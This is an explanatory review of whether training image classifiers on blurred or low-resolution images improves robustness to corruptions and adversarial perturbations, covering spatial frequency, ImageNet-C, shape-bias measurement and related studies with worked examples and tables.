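# Training vision models on blurred or low-resolution images: effects on robustness, shape reliance and accuracy

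## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as dog, clock or truck. On some benchmarks of ordinary photographs, classifiers are now more accurate than people, but they are more easily misled by changes to the image. Camera grain, motion blur, or a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Many researchers think this happens because classifiers depend on fine detail, such as the texture of fur, which small changes to an image can destroy. One proposed remedy is to train classifiers on blurred or low-resolution images, either throughout training or only at the start, so that they have to learn an object's coarse shape. The idea is partly inspired by human infants, who see poorly at birth.

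The question is whether training on blurred images makes classifiers more robust, and how much accuracy they lose on sharp images. Mixing blurred images in throughout training helps against some kinds of image damage, while showing them only at the start helps much less. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight network designs on a mixture of blurred and sharp images and found significant gains on 14 of 19 kinds of damage, though strong blur in training did not help with fog, snow, frost or lowered contrast. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, began with blurred images and gradually sharpened them, and got only a tiny improvement in tolerance of blur. Studies from 2025 report larger gains from early blur, but one method also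 kept supplying blurred images later in training, and another also limited contrast and colour.

### Training and testing a classifier

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most of the experiments use convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer below and records where they match. Early layers respond to edges and fine patterns, later ones to combinations of these, and the last layer gives a score for every category.

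The numbers inside the filters, called weights, start out random. During training, the program takes a batch of labelled images, measures how far the network's scores are from the right labels (the "loss"), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and a full run takes tens or hundreds of them. The network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether shape or texture, so changing the images is a natural way to change what it learns.

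To test a network, the experimenter freezes its weights and shows it images it was not trained on. Yoshihara and colleagues, for example, trained on 40,517 images in 16 categories for 60 epochs and tested on 1,600 others, where random guessing would be right one time in 16. Other studies use ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training photographs, or CIFAR-10, with ten categories and images 32 pixels wide. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered, full-resolution test images that the network classifies correctly, and clean error is the share it misclassifies.

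### Spatial frequency, blur and resolution

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Stripes that go from light to dark and back five times across the image have a frequency of five cycles per image. Any picture is a sum of such striped patterns at many frequencies and angles. Its coarse layout (a dark animal on pale grass) lies mostly in the low frequencies, and its fine texture (the fur) in the high ones. Shape matches low frequencies only loosely, because a crisp outline also needs high frequencies, and a large patch of colour is low-frequency but not much of a shape.

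Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours, with less weight on the more distant ones. The width of the weighting, σ, is in pixels. The effect on a striped pattern has an exact form: blur of width σ multiplies the amplitude of a pattern of frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

Setting this to one half gives f ≈ 0.187/σ. For an image 224 pixels wide, the size many of these experiments use, that is about 42/σ cycles per image.

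| Blur on a 224-pixel image | Amplitude halves at (cycles per image) | Amplitude left at 10 cycles | Amplitude left at 56 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 42 | 96% | 29% |
| σ = 2 | 21 | 85% | 0.7% |
| σ = 4 | 10 | 53% | practically none |
| σ = 8 | 5 | 8% | practically none |

The cut is gradual. At half the halving frequency 84% of the amplitude is still there, and at twice that frequency about 6%. (For σ = 8 Jang and Tong put the halving point at 6 cycles per image, where the formula gives 5.2. They add that this much blur impairs human recognition without abolishing it.)

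Reducing the resolution, unlike blurring, puts a hard limit on the frequencies an image can hold. A striped pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, so a 224-pixel image can hold frequencies up to 112 cycles per image, and a 112-pixel image up to 56. Halving the resolution from 224 pixels therefore removes everything above 56 cycles and can leave everything below it intact. This is a much milder change than strong blur. A blur with σ = 0.75 halves the amplitude at 56 cycles, while a blur with σ = 8 halves it at about 5 cycles, which is the limit for an image about 10 pixels across. Unlike blur, shrinking also makes every object cover fewer pixels, so a filter of fixed size takes in more of the object unless the image is enlarged again.

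The same arithmetic shows why σ alone is a poor guide when comparing studies. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues, 2025) starts training at σ = 8 on 224-pixel images and at σ = 2 on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 blur is stronger relative to image size. It halves the amplitude at 3 cycles per image, which would take σ = 14 on a 224-pixel image.

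### Clean accuracy, common corruptions and adversarial perturbations

"Robust" has at least two meanings in this literature. One is robustness to common corruptions, which are unintended damage to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. The usual test set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four classed as weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each comes in five strengths, which makes 75 versions of the test. Four extra corruptions, including Gaussian blur, are provided for tuning a method before the real test, and Jang and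 Tong's count of 19 includes them. Networks are not supposed to train on any of the 15, because training on the test corruptions makes a network look more robust than it is.

Corruption error is the error rate averaged over corruption types and strengths. For each type, Hendrycks and Dietterich first add up a network's error rates over the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older CNN, so that hard and easy types count equally. They call the average of the 15 ratios "mean Corruption Error", or mCE. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, meaning it made roughly three-quarters as many errors. Raj and colleagues use the name mCE for the plain average of error rates, so their numbers are not comparable with Hendrycks and Dietterich's.

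A low corruption error can also come simply from a low clean error. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much corruption raised each network's error above its clean error. ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet on this measure, and they concluded that years of new designs had barely changed robustness itself. That conclusion is now out of date. In Raj and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with ordinary training, the more recent CNN design ConvNeXt has a higher clean error than ResNet-18 (7.07% against 5.24%) but a much lower corruption error (17.00% against 25.03%).

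The mix of corruptions in ImageNet-C matters when testing blur as a remedy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, objected that it over-represents noise and blur and leaves out rotations, translations and objects blocking the view. They also showed, on a five-category subset of ImageNet, that training on one blur helps with others. A network trained with defocus blur kept 94% of its clean accuracy under motion blur, while an ordinary network kept 74%. Raj and colleagues see no conflict between their training and their test because ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types exclude Gaussian blur. That exclusion is less reassuring given that four of the 15 are similar blurs, although their gains also extended to noise, snow and frost.

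Adversarial perturbations are the other meaning. These are small changes that someone computes in order to make a particular network fail. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), works out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then shifts them all by a small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where x is the image and L the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and usually does more harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast neatly: corruption robustness is average-case performance over a range of damage, while adversarial robustness is worst-case performance within a small budget. An image has tens of thousands of pixel values, and random noise spreads itself over all of them, so very little of it happens to push in the direction where a given network is weakest. An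 attacker spends the whole budget there. Resisting the first therefore gives little assurance about the second. In the other direction, indifference to a change of one or two brightness steps need not help when fog covers half the scene.

In Raj and colleagues' measurements on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy and the two kinds of robustness did not rise and fall together. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Curriculum by smoothing blurs the network's internal signals early in training, and adversarial training adds computed perturbations to the training images. The last column gives the share of PGD attacks that succeeded with ε = 2/255, about two steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

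| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error (%) | Corruption error (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.43 | 24.60 | 54.31 |
| MixUp | 4.40 | 19.00 | 68.01 |
| CutMix | 4.14 | 28.90 | 73.55 |
| Curriculum by smoothing | 5.79 | 27.87 | 46.23 |
| Adversarial training | 6.24 | 16.29 | 21.01 |

CutMix has the best clean error here and the worst of everything else. MixUp helps against corruptions and makes attacks easier, while curriculum by smoothing does the reverse. A comparison on medical images, *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), has an even wider gap inside a single network: its ZACH-ViT model keeps 92% of its clean performance under common corruptions and 18% under PGD. (Such ratios can flatter a weak network. The model that retained most in that comparison also started from a lower clean score on most of the datasets.)

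Neither kind of robustness seems to guarantee the other, so a claim about blur needs a measurement of each. Laugros and colleagues went further and claimed to have proved that the two are independent, which is too strong. The adversarial training in the table lowers corruption error as well as attack success, and Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already broken still made a network's predictions more stable under everyday disturbances.

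### The training regimens

In blur-only training, every image the network sees is blurred, from the first epoch to the last. Yoshihara and colleagues did this with σ fixed at 4. Mixed training uses both blurred and sharp images throughout, and the amount of blur can differ a good deal between studies. Yoshihara and colleagues blurred a random half of each batch, again at σ = 4. Jang and Tong's stronger version drew σ from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 with equal probability, which left a fifth of the images sharp. Their weaker version imitated the blur of everyday eyesight and left 69.4% of the images sharp.

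Blurred-to-sharp training begins with blurred images and ends with sharp ones. In Yoshihara and colleagues' schedule, the blur width σ starts at 4 and drops by one every ten epochs, and the last 20 epochs use only sharp images. Small-to-large training begins with small, low-resolution images and ends with full-size ones. The term "coarse-to-fine training" covers both methods.

Some coarse-to-fine schedules add replay, meaning that they continue to show some images at the blur levels of earlier stages. Raj and colleagues' CIFAR-10 schedule has 13 epochs at σ = 2, then 27 at σ = 1, then 160 nominally sharp ones. But at each stage their program picks the blur for every image from all the levels used so far, in proportion to the epochs assigned to each. During the final stage, 80% of the images are sharp, 13.5% have σ = 1 and 6.5% have σ = 2. The schedule is therefore a blurred opening followed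 by mixed training, so a good result is not by itself evidence that early blur has lasting effects.

### The argument in five premises

The case for training on blurred or low-resolution images runs roughly like this:

1. Ordinary classifiers lean on fine detail.
2. Removing fine detail during training moves them to coarse shape.
3. Coarse shape resists small perturbations.
4. The effect survives the return of sharp images.
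5. The loss of clean accuracy is acceptable.

Jang and Tong, among others, support the first premise. They showed networks striped patterns of different frequencies and found that units in ordinary CNNs respond most strongly to much higher frequencies than units in blur-trained ones do. The premise is still disputed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the best-known version in its title. Texture is not quite the same as high frequency, though, since a network could depend on fine edges without depending on texture.

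The second premise is not obvious, because removing fine detail leaves blotches of colour and the general look of the background as well as shape. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, measured shape bias, which is how often a network goes by shape when an image's shape and texture point to different objects. A training schedule that limited only sharpness raised shape bias from 0.34 to just 0.41, with one network trained per condition. Jang and Tong's strong mixed training raised it above 0.6, so the strength of the blur and the training regimen both seem to matter.

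As for the third premise, a network that ignores everything above 10 cycles per image will ignore a perturbation confined to those frequencies. But fog and lowered contrast also alter the coarse layout of an image, which fits with Jang and Tong's finding that strong blur did not help with either. An adversarial attack can change low frequencies too. FGSM computes its perturbation from the gradient of the network under attack, so if that network relies on low frequencies, the perturbation will tend to fall there.

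Coarse-to-fine training depends most on the fourth premise, which has fared worst in tests so far. Jang and Tong report that, in their earlier work, networks trained on blurred and then clear objects could at first recognise the blurred ones, but this ability was "quickly lost". *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023) describes a similar result by Avberšek and colleagues, in which the benefits lasted only while blurred images stayed in the training. Face recognition may be an exception. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* cites work on faces in which blurred-to-sharp training generalised best across levels of blur.

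More recent evidence suggests a possible reason the effect fades. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary training, without blur. They found that the first layers respond most similarly to a clean image and its damaged copy early in training, and less similarly later. Freezing those layers at an early stage raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. If training on sharp images wears away the robustness that develops early in ordinary training, it may well also wear away robustness gained from blur.

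Mixed training does not need the fourth premise, because blurred images stay in the training set throughout. It may not need the first three either, because a network can learn to tolerate blur by training on blurred images, whether or not it relies more on shape. Yoshihara and colleagues' mixed training had roughly this result, with tolerance of blur similar to people's but only a slight shift towards shape. Good scores after mixed training are useful in themselves, but they are weak evidence for the chain of reasoning above.

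The last premise depends on where the classifier will work. If a training regimen raises clean error by a points and lowers corruption error by b, the classifier makes fewer mistakes overall when the share of damaged images exceeds a/(a + b). In Raj and colleagues' single run with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, clean error rose from 13.12% to 15.24% and corruption error fell from 53.66% to 49.23%. The break-even share is about 32%, which is high for a photo library but perhaps not for a camera on a lorry in winter. Blur does not always reduce clean accuracy. Jinsi and colleagues found that early blur improved the learning of everyday categories such as dog and car, but only when the images were in greyscale.

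## Why reliance on fine detail makes a classifier fragile

Fine detail that people can hardly see is often enough for a classifier to identify an object. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) reports the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers trained and tested on images with most spatial frequencies removed. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies, which left images that looked like globs of colour, and above 50% with only the highest, which left images that were nearly invisible until amplified. An ordinary network in the same study scored 76% on intact images. A network can therefore improve its accuracy by using fine detail, but training only on undamaged images does not teach it that this detail is easy to destroy.

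In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran a related test on CIFAR-10. They split each image into a coarse part, containing patterns of up to r cycles per image, and a fine part, containing everything above that. They then trained a ResNet-18 on only one part and tested it on intact images.

| Cut-off r (cycles per image) | Accuracy after training on the coarse part (%) | Accuracy after training on the fine part (%) |
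|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 75.2 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 12.8 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, and ordinary training in this set-up gives 85.6%. Yin and colleagues got 50% from fine detail, so the low scores in the last column don't mean that fine detail is uninformative. They tested on filtered images, whereas Wang and colleagues tested on intact ones, which also contain coarse structure. The network had never seen coarse structure in training, and this probably disrupted its predictions. The bottom row is more informative, because a cut-off of 16 cycles removes only the finest diagonal patterns from a 32-pixel image, and accuracy is still 8 points below ordinary training.

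Wang and colleagues also show eight test images that an ordinary network classified correctly from the intact picture and from the fine part alone, but wrongly from the coarse part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. They selected these images, so the examples show that such cases exist but not that they are common. They use these cases to derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If removing the fine part changes a network's answer, the network cannot be both right on that image and robust to changes of that size, because the removal is itself a perturbation. The logic is sound, but removing the fine part can change an image much more than the perturbations in most attack tests do.

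So the first premise is true if it means that ordinary classifiers use fine detail as well as coarse structure, but not if it means that they neglect coarse structure. Yin and colleagues found that accuracy falls much faster when low frequencies are removed than when high ones are. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity by splitting a network's gradient into frequencies, and found that the balance depends on the dataset, training method and architecture.

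### A linear example

A toy classifier makes it clear why fine detail is a liability. Suppose two patterns reveal the class of an image. The coarse pattern c is +1 on the left half of the image and −1 on the right half. The fine pattern s is a checkerboard, with +1 and −1 on alternate pixels. An image of class y, where y is either +1 or −1, is

x = y(0.2c + 0.01s),

with brightness on a scale of length 1 and zero at mid-grey. To read off the strength of a pattern, multiply it by the image pixel by pixel and take the average. This gives A = 0.2y for the coarse pattern and B = 0.01y for the fine one.

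One classifier rescales both readings so that they count equally. Its score is A/0.2 + B/0.01 = 2y, and its answer is the sign of the score. The margin is the score's distance from zero on the correct side, so this classifier has a margin of 2. Another classifier uses only A/0.2 = y and has a margin of 1. Both are always right on clean images, and the first looks safer with its larger margin.

An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can flip the first classifier's answer. The best attack adds a faint checkerboard of the opposite sign, which shifts B by 0.031. Rescaling turns that shift into a loss of 0.031/0.01, or about 3.1, so the score drops from 2 to about −1.1. The best attack on the coarse-only classifier shifts A by 0.031, which lowers the score by 0.031/0.2, or about 0.16, and leaves a margin of 0.84. Flipping the first classifier's answer takes a change of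 about five brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, while flipping the second's takes about 51.

Rescaling causes the damage because dividing by 0.01 makes a faint pattern count 100 times as much, regardless of its source. Wang and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in real networks. Batch normalisation, a common layer that brings internal signals to a standard scale, seems to help networks pick up high-frequency signals that would otherwise be too weak to matter. In their tests, batch normalisation helped least when the training images contained only the coarsest patterns.

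How easily an attacker can overwrite a pattern in this example depends on the pattern's amplitude relative to the change the attacker may make, not on its frequency. A coarse pattern with an amplitude of 0.01 would be just as easy to overwrite as a fine one of the same amplitude. Coarse patterns are safer in practice because natural images have most of their amplitude at low frequencies. The example also favors the coarse-only classifier by assuming that a coarse pattern always identifies the class. When a cat and a small dog have similar outlines, discarding the fur detail reduces accuracy.

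Wang and colleagues tried a crude version of the remedy on a trained network. They smoothed its first-layer filters, by adding to each weight a multiple of its neighbours, so that the filters responded less to fine detail. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under a PGD attack (ε = 0.03) rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network scored 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on clean images. It had smooth filters too, but smoothness clearly accounts for little of its robustness. (They did not retrain the smoothed network, which makes the clean score worse than it need be.)

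### Random noise and worst-case changes

Random noise barely affects the first toy classifier. On a 224 × 224 greyscale image, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.031 nearly cancels out over the 50,176 pixels and shifts B by only about 0.00014, compared with a signal of 0.01. Real networks are more vulnerable to noise because they detect fine detail with filters a few pixels wide. Within a 3 × 3 patch, the same noise shifts the reading by about 0.01, as much as the signal.

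Removing detail reduces this kind of noise. Replacing each block of k × k pixels with its average divides the standard deviation of the noise by k, because the noise is independent across pixels. With k = 4, noise of 0.031 shrinks to 0.008, and the checkerboard vanishes. A Gaussian blur of σ pixels has a similar effect, multiplying the noise by roughly 0.28/σ.

But averaging doesn't shrink a perturbation that has the same sign across each block. An attacker who knows about the averaging can raise or lower whole blocks by 0.031, although this leaves one choice per block instead of one per pixel. Removing detail should therefore help much more against random noise than against a worst-case perturbation. It will also stop a fine-grained attack computed for a different network, so testing with such attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is.

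Yin and colleagues make the same point about JPEG compression, which several groups had proposed as a defence because it discards high frequencies. An attacker who can't use high frequencies can use lower ones instead. When they added striped patterns to images one frequency at a time, an ordinary network was vulnerable at nearly every frequency except the very lowest, although adversarial perturbations of such a network do contain a larger share of high frequencies than natural images do. After adversarial training, the perturbations that still worked had shifted towards low frequencies.

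The gap between random and worst-case changes also grows with the size of the image, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out. Take a single unit that adds up d pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. Programmers usually start the weights at a typical size of 1/√d, so that the output has the same scale whatever d is. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel, and the output moves by about ε. An attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, so all d contributions add up:

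d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that a classifier's vulnerability to small perturbations grows in proportion to d, the number of input values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later proved that it grows as √d in nearly all common architectures at the start of training. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training and faded only when they strongly penalised steep responses to the input. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, while for a 224 × 224 colour image √d is about 388.

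On this theory, a classifier for 112-pixel images should be about half as vulnerable as one for 224-pixel images. This benefit depends on the size of the images in use, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to last in small-to-large training, which ends at full resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the networks rather than the images, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other more at higher resolution, which should make classification easier. They also observed that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could still raise test accuracy but badly damaged robustness. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that robustness appears early in ordinary training and then declines.

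### Why removing detail makes fog worse

The toy example can also go the other way. Let a bank of fog brighten the right half of an image of class +1, adding −0.3c to it. The coarse reading A falls from 0.2 to −0.1, and the coarse-only classifier gets the image wrong. The classifier that uses both patterns has a score of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and is still right. (Real fog would weaken the checkerboard as well. If it halved it, the score would be zero.)

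Yin and colleagues measured this trade-off in real networks. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with a filter in front of the network. The low-pass filter kept only frequencies up to about 22 cycles per image, roughly where a blur of σ = 2 halves the amplitude. The high-pass filter removed only the very lowest frequencies. They trained another network without a filter, on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the five strengths of each corruption.

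| Test images | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | Noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 52.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 69.6 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 70.0 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 35.8 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
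| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9 | 52.4 | 47.9 | 57.4 |

The low-pass filter raises accuracy by 18 points on frosted glass and lowers it by 17 on fog. The high-pass filter lowers accuracy on frosted glass and raises it on fog. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the frequencies each corruption disturbs. Relative to what natural images contain, blur and noise mostly disturb high frequencies, while fog and lowered contrast mostly disturb low ones. A network that has learned to do without high frequencies depends more on low ones, so it loses accuracy when fog alters them.

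Some results fit this explanation less well. The low-pass filter added only 4 points on Gaussian noise, even though it ought to suit random noise. Training on noise added 25, but that network was tested on the same corruption it was trained on. The filter also lowered accuracy on JPEG-compressed images by 9 points, although JPEG compression mainly affects fine detail. Overall, the filter gained 1.5 points on corrupted images and lost 5.4 on clean ones, so by the break-even formula given earlier, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than 78% of the images were corrupted. However, the filter differs somewhat from blur training because it was applied to the test images too.

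Frequency alone doesn't fully predict robustness. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, it became more tolerant of low-frequency patterns but much worse at classifying foggy images. On the densest fog, accuracy fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss, because natural images contain little at those frequencies, whereas ignoring low frequencies means losing most of the image.

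Some ways of improving robustness avoid this trade-off. In the same ImageNet tests, AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy from 57% to 65% on fog, from 45% to 58% on Gaussian noise, and by one point on clean images. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. One coarse-to-fine method shows the opposite pattern to the low-pass filter. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports small gains on fog and contrast and small losses on noise after small-to-large training.

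### Which frequencies people and networks use

People are more robust than networks, and they seem to rely most on a middle band of spatial frequencies rather than the coarsest ones. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 14 people and 76 trained networks on greyscale, low-contrast ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They added noise to one octave (a doubling of frequency) at a time and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough, the observer must be sensitive to that band.

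People were sensitive to noise in a band 1.00 octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest, and their sensitivity peaked at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bands ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer (highest frequency about five times the lowest) to 5.98 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (about 63 times). The networks were sensitive to noise both above and below the human band, so a preference for fine detail is only part of the difference between networks and people.

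This casts some doubt on the idea that strong blur makes networks see as people do. On a 224-pixel image, a blur of σ = 4 leaves less than 1% of the amplitude at 28 cycles, which removes nearly all of the band that matters most to people. People can still recognise blurred objects, evidently by using lower frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues point out that masking frequencies with noise and filtering them out give different results in humans, so their band does not include every frequency people can use.

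Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's frequency band might make it more robust, but their data are mixed. Across all the networks, those with narrower bands relied more on shape. Among the adversarially trained ones, those with wider bands resisted attacks better, and the band's width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the differences in robustness. More adversarial training widened the band further, but the study left open whether the band's properties in turn affect robustness. Blur training may also widen the band, since Jang and Tong found that it broadened the range of frequencies to which individual units respond in most of their networks.

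Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They used networks trained to make their internal responses more like recordings of human brain activity, which makes networks harder to attack. They measured each network's reliance on different frequencies by computing attacks on it and finding which frequencies held the perturbations' energy. Robustness rose with reliance on the human band (a rank correlation of 0.98) and on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87). It fell with reliance on the finest octave, from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81). Taken alone, these correlations would seem to strongly support coarse vision.

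Then they trained new networks to rely on chosen frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the striped patterns outside a chosen band, so that only that band carried usable information about the object. The networks shifted towards the chosen band. Those that shifted to the human band became easier to attack, especially when 50% of the images were scrambled. Those that shifted to low frequencies became slightly more robust at best, although their shift was much larger than in the brain-guided networks. Pushing networks towards both bands at once also made them less robust, and plain filtering instead of scrambling did not improve robustness. Each condition had five training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

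Shao and colleagues conclude that reliance on low frequencies is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust, not the main cause of their robustness. This seriously weakens the third premise for adversarial attacks, because a network can rely on coarse features and still combine them in a way that an attacker can exploit. Their experiments do not cover fog, noise or other common corruptions, for which Yin and colleagues provide better evidence that frequency matters.

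### Slow functions and coarse images

Neural networks learn low frequencies first, in the sense that they fit outputs that vary slowly with the input before outputs that vary rapidly. This is also used as an argument for starting with blurred images, but blurring removes high frequencies from the image, which is a different sense of the word. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) call the effect spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, from a single input number. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones had larger amplitudes. In a further test on handwritten digits, they added a wave to the target outputs. A slow wave harmed the network's performance, but the network fitted a fast one only late in training, after it had learned the digits.

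Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training can be split into separate directions, each with its own speed, and that simpler functions are easier to learn when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere.

None of this involves spatial frequency. In the linear example, the fine reading B depends only on the checkerboard, the highest spatial frequency an image can hold, but B is linear in the pixels and so is about as slow as a function can be. The function sin(1000A) depends only on the coarse pattern but oscillates rapidly as that pattern changes. A network strongly biased toward slow functions could therefore learn B easily and never learn sin(1000A). *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) calls spatial frequency "input frequency" and the rate at which a function varies with its input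 "response frequency".

Networks tend to learn the coarse parts of images early, seemingly because of the images and their labels. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, after one epoch of training on intact images, a network could classify about 40% of the training images from their coarsest part (r = 4). When they shuffled the labels, so that coarse structure no longer predicted the answer, the network learned almost nothing from that part. They conjecture that networks learn coarse structure first because this is the quickest way to lower the loss. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found that spectral bias in image classifiers is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images, so the two kinds of frequency are connected through the data.

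Networks trained on sharp images already learn coarse patterns before fine detail to some extent, yet they are still fragile. Starting with blurred images must therefore do more than put coarse patterns first if it is to help.

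## What the shape-bias score measures, and whether shape brings robustness

Several studies of blur training use the shape-bias score to judge whether a network has come to rely more on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test behind this score and argued that relying on shape makes a network more robust. Later work has challenged both the score and the claim about robustness.

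### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories are five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They also collected 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur, while the textures for many man-made objects showed many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles.

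They then used style transfer to merge an object photograph with a texture photograph. A program adjusts the pixels of an image until a trained CNN responds to its layout much as it does to the object photograph, and the correlations between the CNN's filters match those for the texture photograph. These correlations record which small patterns occur together but not where. The result might be a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

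With five images for every pairing of a shape category and a texture category, the set has 1,280 images. In 80 of them the shape and the texture belong to the same category, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. For the networks, the experimenters mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories to the same 16. If n_s answers name the shape's category and n_t name the texture's, then

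shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

The formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People scored 0.96, while four networks trained on ImageNet scored 0.43 (AlexNet), 0.31 (GoogLeNet), 0.22 (ResNet-50) and 0.17 (VGG-16). All four networks had classified every source photograph correctly, so they could recognise the objects when shape and texture did not conflict. Some newer models score higher. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.60 for a large OpenCLIP model trained on images paired with text.

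### Raising the score without seeing shape better

Suppose a model gives 400 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 600 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 400/(400 + 200), or 0.67, but only a third of all its answers match the shape. The table compares it with two other invented models.

| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | Share of all answers naming the shape |
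|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at texture | 400 | 600 | 200 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Poor at texture | 400 | 200 | 600 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Good at shape | 800 | 400 | 0 | 0.67 | 67% |

A model can move from the top row to the middle one just by losing its ability to recognise textures. This is a particular concern with blur, which removes texture whether or not the network learns anything about shape.

Wolff and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original test, showed that this worry is justified. When they blurred the test images, the OpenCLIP model's shape bias rose steadily with the amount of blur. They had not changed the model's weights, so it could not have learned anything new about shape. They attribute to the same effect the 0.99 score of Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 pixels, which removes much of the texture.

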